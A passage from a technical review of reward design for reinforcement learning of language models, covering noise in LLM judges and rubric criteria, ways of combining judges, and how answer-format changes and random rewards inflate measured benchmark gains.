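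| All eight at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With one verdict per response, all three criteria can produce four passes and four failures, and GRPO then gives advantages of +1 and −1. A single verdict is always 0 or 1, so its distribution depends only on the average pass rate. That rate is 50% in every row, so no statistical method can use single verdicts to separate real differences between responses from noise in the judge.

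Judging each response five times shows the difference between the two criteria. Under the criterion in the top row, each response passes either all five times or never, while under the one in the bottom row, most responses pass two or three times.

### Screening a judge before training

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a test that Thomson Reuters used while training models for legal, tax and news work. The judge scores several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts, and it scores every response several times with identical settings. The variance between scores of the same response, averaged over responses, is the rescoring noise. The researchers also calculate the variance within a group when each response has only one score, as in training. This second variance contains both the real differences and the noise, so they subtract the noise:

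ratio² = (variance of single scores within a group) / (rescoring variance) − 1

A ratio of 0 means that all the apparent differences come from rescoring noise, and a ratio of 1 means that real differences and noise are equally large. As an example, suppose that rescoring the same response gives a standard deviation of 0.10. The last column uses the formula from *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* for a response one standard deviation above the mean of a group of eight, assuming normally distributed errors:

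| Standard deviation of single scores in a group | Ratio | Chance that the response gets a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.11 | 0.46 | 31% |
| 0.14 | 0.98 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 1.73 | 3% |

The observed spread can therefore look respectable when most of it is noise.

Chen and colleagues found the ratio imperfect but useful for predicting whether a reward would improve during training. They use it to reject poor combinations of judge, prompt and reasoning effort, and to find out how many criteria a judge can assess in one call. In an earlier training stage, they guarded against the same problem by discarding pairs of responses whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10.

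A high ratio doesn't show that the judge is right. A judge that consistently prefers long responses would also pass, so the scores are also compared with expert assessments. Rescoring identical text also doesn't measure how rewording affects the scores. Gemini-3-Flash had no rescoring noise on the travel plans, so its ratio would be infinite. Scoring reworded copies of each response as well would reveal any sensitivity to wording. The ratio can also change during training, because it depends on how much the policy's responses differ.

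### Repeating verdicts and dropping unreliable criteria

Yin and colleagues use the decomposition during training. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the judge gives each response five verdicts on every criterion. A statistical model then estimates, for each criterion, the probability that the reliability of the five-verdict average is at least one half. If this probability is below 0.55, the trainer drops the criterion for all 16 responses. It always keeps criteria that have large weights or too little evidence for a decision.

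The baseline also averaged five verdicts but kept every criterion, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropping criteria. Over five test sets, the method raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 30.6 to 33.7 and that of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 43.9 to 47.5. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria with larger differences between responses but does not check whether those differences repeat, reached 32.1 and 45.6.

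The choice of criteria and the threshold both matter, as these results for the smaller policy show:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench | PRBench (finance and law), easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 39.6 |
| Random criteria, same proportion as at threshold 0.55 | 43.1 | 38.9 |
| Threshold 0.40 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 49.7 | 43.0 |
| Threshold 0.70 | 44.6 | 39.5 |

On HealthBench, the lowest threshold removed 1.6% of criteria and the highest 25.8%. This sensitivity is partly due to the statistical model's starting assumptions, which give a criterion a 48% chance of being reliable before any verdicts are counted. A threshold of 0.40 therefore keeps a criterion unless the verdicts count against it, while 0.55 removes it unless the verdicts count in its favor or one of the exceptions applies. The scores at each threshold come from the test sets, so the gain at the best threshold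 may be somewhat optimistic.

The same model served as judge in training and testing, but a blind comparison by experts supports the result. On HealthBench, the experts preferred the new policy's response in 72 of 100 pairs and the baseline's in 9. On PRBench, they preferred the new policy's response in 79 pairs and the baseline's in 18.

The evidence about agreement with experts is harder to interpret. With the training judge, wrong pass-or-fail decisions on PRBench fell from 27.8% of all decisions to 1.8%. The method dropped only 15.1% of decisions, so even if all of them were wrong, 12.7% would remain. Much of the improvement must therefore have another cause.

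Five verdicts need five times as many judge calls as one. The calls can run in parallel, and training took less than 3% longer than with the baseline. But the judge had its own server with 16 GPUs, twice as many as were used to train the smaller policy. Seven verdicts required 40% more calls than five and changed the results by at most 0.54 points.

### Averaging over criteria

A rubric with many criteria already averages several verdicts. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much this reduces noise. If each criterion's score has an independent error with variance τ², the error of the weighted average has variance

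τ²/M, where M = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w stands for the weights of the criteria, and M is the effective number of criteria. Ten criteria with equal weights give M = 10. If one criterion has a weight of 10 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, M is 361/109, or about 3.3.

Bhattarai and colleagues note that correlated errors do not average away. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, ten equally weighted criteria reduce noise only as much as 2.7 independent ones would, by the formula used earlier for correlated checker errors. Adding more criteria cannot reduce noise beyond the equivalent of 3.3 independent ones.

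Scoring with a checklist can increase noise. When Gemini-3-Flash scored travel plans with eight travelers, its score variance across rewrites was 1.57 with a single overall score, 0.82 with a rubric of fixed dimensions, and 2.22 with a checklist of yes-or-no items. One likely reason is that rewording can change the verdict on several items at once.

Lower noise did not guarantee a better policy. Before training, the policy scored 6.17 on a measure of benefit to the group. Training with the overall score raised this to 6.50, with the rubric to 6.31, and with the checklist to 6.28. A method that scored each traveler's satisfaction separately and fixed the travelers' weights before evaluating a plan reached 7.07.

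Averaging also dilutes the signal when few criteria distinguish the responses. Suppose one criterion separates good responses from bad ones by a full point, with a noise standard deviation of 0.4. By itself, its signal is 2.5 times the noise. Averaging it with nine equally noisy criteria that show no real difference reduces the signal to 0.1 and the noise to 0.126, a ratio of 0.8. Dropping unreliable criteria can therefore help even though it leaves fewer to average.

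*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) treats a rubric like an exam. A small network predicts from the text how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the quality level that best fits the judge's verdicts on all the criteria. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over GRPO with fixed weights. When the judge checked only half of the criteria, chosen for how informative they were, the score stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric. Each result comes from a single training run.

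In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a judge to link each verdict to a reasoning step and reward the steps separately, rather than combining the verdicts into one score for the whole response. The trainer normalizes the step rewards across the group, separately normalizes the reward for the final answer and format, and adds the two parts to get the advantage. Noise in the verdicts therefore cannot change the part that depends on the final answer, though it still affects the rubric part. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 3.57 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks than with ordinary rubric rewards.

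### Combining several judges

Averaging the scores of two judges with independent errors can give a noisier reward than using the better judge alone. If the better judge has error variance a and the other has error variance b, the average has variance (a + b)/4, which is lower than a only if b is less than 3a.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, simply averaging the judges' scores did not beat using the better judge alone. They therefore developed RaRE, which weights each judge by its confidence and drops responses on which the judges disagree.

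RaRE measures a judge's confidence using the probabilities the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. These give an expected rating and a variance, and the judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while another gives equal probability to 2 and 4. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

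If the ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, usually 30% or 1.2 points, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average of the group's undisputed responses. Its advantage is then zero. The HealthBench results were:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
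| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped (RaRE) | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, but RaRE still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the responses. On GPQA Diamond, RaRE's score of 0.412 was not significantly higher than the best single judge's 0.406.

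The reason for the HealthBench gain is uncertain. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and both judges only decided which responses to drop, the score rose from 0.339 to just 0.342. The results also varied erratically with the threshold for dropping responses. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Differences between training runs probably explain part of this variation.

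The disagreements were also systematic. In four additional runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the dropped responses. A constant difference in leniency is harmless because subtracting the group mean removes it, but RaRE's rule counts it as disagreement. The rule can also discard a justified low score, as in the bone marrow case. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing the ratings would avoid the leniency problem, but the rule could still discard justified low scores.

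### Noise behind high agreement

A criterion can be unreliable even if repeated verdicts on it nearly always agree. Two verdicts on the same response disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the judge noise is half the rate of disagreement. If repeated verdicts agree 99% of the time, for example, the noise variance is 0.005. How much this matters depends on how often responses pass:

| Average pass rate | Total variance of one verdict | Share due to judge noise |
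|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 51% |

Small disagreements also add up over a rubric. If each verdict has a 99% chance of repeating, independently of the others, two gradings of a response on 20 criteria agree on every criterion only 82% of the time. The total scores of some responses can therefore change even when nearly all verdicts are stable.

The amount of noise also depends on the task. Yin and colleagues call a criterion unstable if its noise exceeds 0.05, which means that repeated verdicts agree less than 90% of the time. More than 40% of criteria were unstable during training on HealthBench, and a smaller share were unstable on PRBench. It is usually easier to judge whether a calculation contains a particular error than whether medical advice is cautious enough.

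### Judges that give nearly every response the same score

A judge can also be repeatable because it hardly distinguishes between responses. If it gives all eight responses in a group 4 out of 5 every time, there is no rescoring noise, but the identical scores provide no learning signal. If random error changed one of those scores to 3, GRPO would give that response an advantage of −2.65.

Frequent agreement between judges can hide noise in their scores. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), three judges rating one set of responses from 0 to 4 gave the same rating 81% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so the judges would often agree by chance. For example, two judges who each gave a 4 to a random 90% of responses and a 3 to the rest would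 agree 82% of the time.

The screening ratio needs to be paired with a check on the absolute spread of the scores. If a judge always gives the same score, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. If it almost always gives the same score, a few tiny but repeatable differences can produce a high ratio.

More detailed scoring can restore some spread. For reasoning and drafting tasks, Chen and colleagues score four to six criteria from 1 to 7 and combine them with a geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down strongly. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. RaRE's expected ratings can separate two responses that would both receive a 4. The exam model of Yazdani and colleagues separates responses by taking into account how difficult the criteria were. With equally informative criteria, it separated 83.3% of the pairs of medical responses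 that met the same number of criteria, and 39.3% of such pairs in science.

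## How much of the measured improvement is format

Benchmarks usually score a model with the same kind of program that supplies rewards in training, one that extracts the final answer from the text. A model can therefore gain points by learning where to write its answer. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) answers 60% of questions correctly but puts only half of its answers in a box. With an extractor that recognizes only boxes, it scores about 30%. If training teaches it to box every answer, its score rises to 60%, although it answers no more questions correctly.

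### The same outputs scored by different extractors

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect in publicly released models. It compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. The main benchmarks were MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. Researchers often treat gains on these tests as evidence that skills learned in mathematics transfer to other subjects.

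Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark under two prompts. One prompt asked for the letter in a box, and the other added no request about format. Lyu then scored the same outputs with extractors copied from public code and with one fixed extractor. The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. If it finds no answer, the question counts as wrong. Lyu splits the gain as follows:

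reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, with a public extractor

gain in answers = the same difference, with the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − gain in answers

On an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that recognizes only boxed answers marks only the trained model's as correct. Over 500 questions, the trained model gains 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the corrected one. The remaining 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, come from format.

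Other extractors give still other results for the same outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks for the letter | Gain on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | a box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high an estimate of the improvement not due to format. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually in an option the model had written on its own line. Counting these 43 answers as correct would raise the base model's score by 8.6 points. Language models graded both models' responses to a sample of 80 questions and marked 90% of each model's responses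 correct.

Lyu's main result pools 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each combining one pair, benchmark, prompt and public extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but it was 4.0 points with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the gain came from format. Among outputs in which the fixed extractor could find an answer, 29.5% of those from the base models and 66.9% of those from the trained models contained a box.

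The result does not depend heavily on the fixed extractor. When language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them, the format share was 77%. No person read the responses. The share was 79% with the prompt that asked for a box and 86% with the other prompt. It fell to 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, instead of only those with a clear gain.

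### Where the format gain was small

The 82% figure applies to the specific models and extractors tested. Three of the four pairs use Qwen models and account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. Format accounted for about 84% of the gain with the two extractors that recognize only boxed answers, but 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor.

Lyu also did not reproduce any published scores. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which released most of these models, used an evaluation script based on the Qwen2.5-Math code, which can find answer letters outside a box, so the 82% does not estimate the error in its published results. But the same problem could affect other releases. Lyu surveyed 18 of them and found 17 multiple-choice results outside the training domain, at least 13 of which relied on extracting answers from generated text.

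A format gain can occur only if the base and trained models write their answers in different places. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs from both models contained a box, and extractors that recognize only boxes measured almost no format gain.

Format also accounted for only 2.1% of the measured improvement in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it, and the trained model rarely boxed answers when the prompt didn't. One pair of base and trained models is not enough to tell whether the difference comes from model size, the training recipe or the base model.

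The prompt can matter as much. In a pilot test of one 7-billion-parameter pair on MMLU, Lyu replaced the default system message with a request for a boxed letter. The format share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same pair under the two main prompts. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, so most of the remaining gain came from giving an answer at all. Learning to finish a response is more than a layout change, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

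### What transfers from GSM8K to MATH-500

Format can also account for gains in mathematics if the base model seldom uses the required layout. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required both the right number and an answer in the specified tags or box. Before training, the model used this layout in only about 9% of responses.

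They scored each response in three ways. Strict accuracy requires the right answer in the required layout, lenient accuracy requires only the right answer, and the tag rate is the share of responses with the required layout. The table shows changes in percentage points after training with GRPO:

| Training problems | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, lenient | MATH-500, strict | MATH-500, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
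| GSM8K | +23 | +5 | +13 | +3 |
| MATH | +14 | +8 | +6 | −1 |
| Both | +23 | +10 | +12 | −1 |

Training on GSM8K's grade-school problems raised strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 by 13 points but lenient accuracy by only 3, so about 10 of the 13 points came from format.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. In one test, training raised the tag rate from 9.2% to 53.3% and lenient accuracy from 27.5% to 30.8%. Strict accuracy more than tripled, from 5.0% to 17.5%.

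Du and colleagues also identified directions in the network's activations that training had strengthened, many of them linked to paragraph breaks and mathematical delimiters. Adding these directions to the base model's activations, without any training, raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%. This supports the view that formatting caused most of the early gain. The confidence intervals are wide because they are based on about 120 test problems.

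Longer training also improved the answers themselves. After 2,000 additional steps, lenient accuracy had risen from the base model's 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. By the lenient measure, about 11 of the 36 points gained in strict accuracy came from better answers. The formatting changes came first, so a short experiment can miss most of the improvement in the answers.

### Gains from random rewards

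Some training gains come from neither better formatting nor information in the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using several replacements for the correctness reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
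| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any nonempty box | 13.8 points |

On Qwen2.5-Math, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. On Llama and OLMo models, they usually had little effect or lowered accuracy, so the result is better evidence about Qwen2.5-Math than about random rewards in general.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in up to 95.6% of its solutions. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

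Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" brought out the same habit and raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. In another test, the gain from the box reward disappeared when the reward excluded responses that contained Python. The box reward therefore seems to have worked mainly by encouraging code, so a gain from a format reward is not necessarily a format gain in Lyu's sense.

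The low starting score also makes the gains look larger. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, which marks the parts of a conversation, sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models. Training can then recover ability that the template had hidden. In an essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized evaluations. According to Lyu, most of the papers reported lower base-model accuracies than the official figures.

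### Clipping, contamination and model strength

Without clipping, random rewards have an expected update of zero, and researchers disagree about why they help anyway.

Clipping could bias training toward what the model already does often, such as writing code. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before clipping stops the increase, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved results, although some runs improved by chance.

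*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports nearly the opposite for the same model and training problems. Several runs without clipping improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and in the paper's calculation the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping could still be the cause, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards, while even a small bias can build up over many updates.

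Contamination is another possible explanation. If the model saw the test problems during pretraining, random rewards could strengthen memorized solutions. Results on AIME fit this explanation. Random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training cutoff, the replacement rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

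*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that stronger models benefit more. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, then collapsed around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. The paper explains this by the expected loss of useful signal in a group with n correct responses out of G:

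expected loss = n(G − n)/G

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either two or 14 are correct, so the formula does not by itself favor strong models. The loss also equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided. It can explain why random rewards do less harm in some groups, but not why they help.

Mao and colleagues found that random rewards also improved OLMo models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which is evidence that contamination is not the full explanation. In their experiment with identical responses and rewards, two checkpoints learned very different amounts, so the quality of the sampled responses is not the full explanation either. They argue that the outcome depends on cues in the prompt and on abilities the starting model has but does not yet use reliably.

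Mao and colleagues tested the role of the prompt by replacing the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the instruction was also random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction also specified where to write the answer, so part of the gain could come from format. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

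The dispute remained unresolved in 2026. In a February revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping and state that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect better ability. Mao and colleagues, writing in September, do not settle on a mechanism. Contamination and the models' existing behavior can both contribute to the gains, but neither explains why results from the same training vary so much between runs.

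### Differences between repeated runs

Comparing two reward designs with only one run each can give the wrong answer. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo checkpoint four times with correct rewards, changing only the random seed. Final scores on generated arithmetic problems ranged from 61.5% to 90.5%, with an average of 82.0%. The two middle runs must have averaged 88%, so three runs did about equally well and one fell far behind.

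The standard deviation of these results is about 14 points. By the usual formula for comparing averages, confirming a 10-point difference between two rewards would therefore take about 30 runs of each. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four runs, one of which is an outlier. This checkpoint also started at only 2.5%, which may have made its training unusually variable.

Results with random rewards varied even more. Starting from a later checkpoint that scored 13.5%, four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average over all eight was 40.3%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Two research teams that each made one run would have a 50% chance of reaching opposite conclusions. Such variation could explain some of the conflicting results about clipping.

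Experiments on reward design often use one to five runs per method. Sahoo used one, and the tool-calling experiment in *GDPO* used five. This is often too few to confirm a difference of a few points. More test questions make each run's score more precise, but they do not reduce the differences between runs.

Format can add to these differences when the scorer accepts only answers in the required layout. Suppose two runs answer 40% of questions correctly, but one uses the layout half the time and the other 90% of the time. Their scores would be about 20% and 36%, and a researcher could mistake the difference for an effect of the reward on reasoning.

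### Checks for a gain in ability

Rescoring saved outputs is the easiest check because it requires no new training. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs, and rescoring both the base and fine-tuned models with a second extractor that also accepts answers in the text. If most of the gain disappears, it came mainly from format. A very lenient extractor can accept wrong answers, so a person should read some of the responses on which the extractors disagree.

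The base model should also get a prompt that helps it use the right format. Du and colleagues compared training with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained model, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On GSM8K, worked examples produced almost all of the gain without any training. On MATH-500, they produced only 9 of the 25 points, so format and familiarity with the task are less likely to explain the rest.

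Sampling the base model many times can show whether training taught it to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong with greedy decoding and the trained model got right. The base model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Greater reliability is useful, but it does not show that the model learned new methods.

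A control run with random or format-only rewards measures how much of the gain requires information about correct answers. It should use the same model, prompts and number of steps as the main run, and several seeds. Repeating the comparison on a model from another family helps show whether the result depends on behavior specific to Qwen, and testing on newly written problems reduces the chance that the test problems were in the training data.
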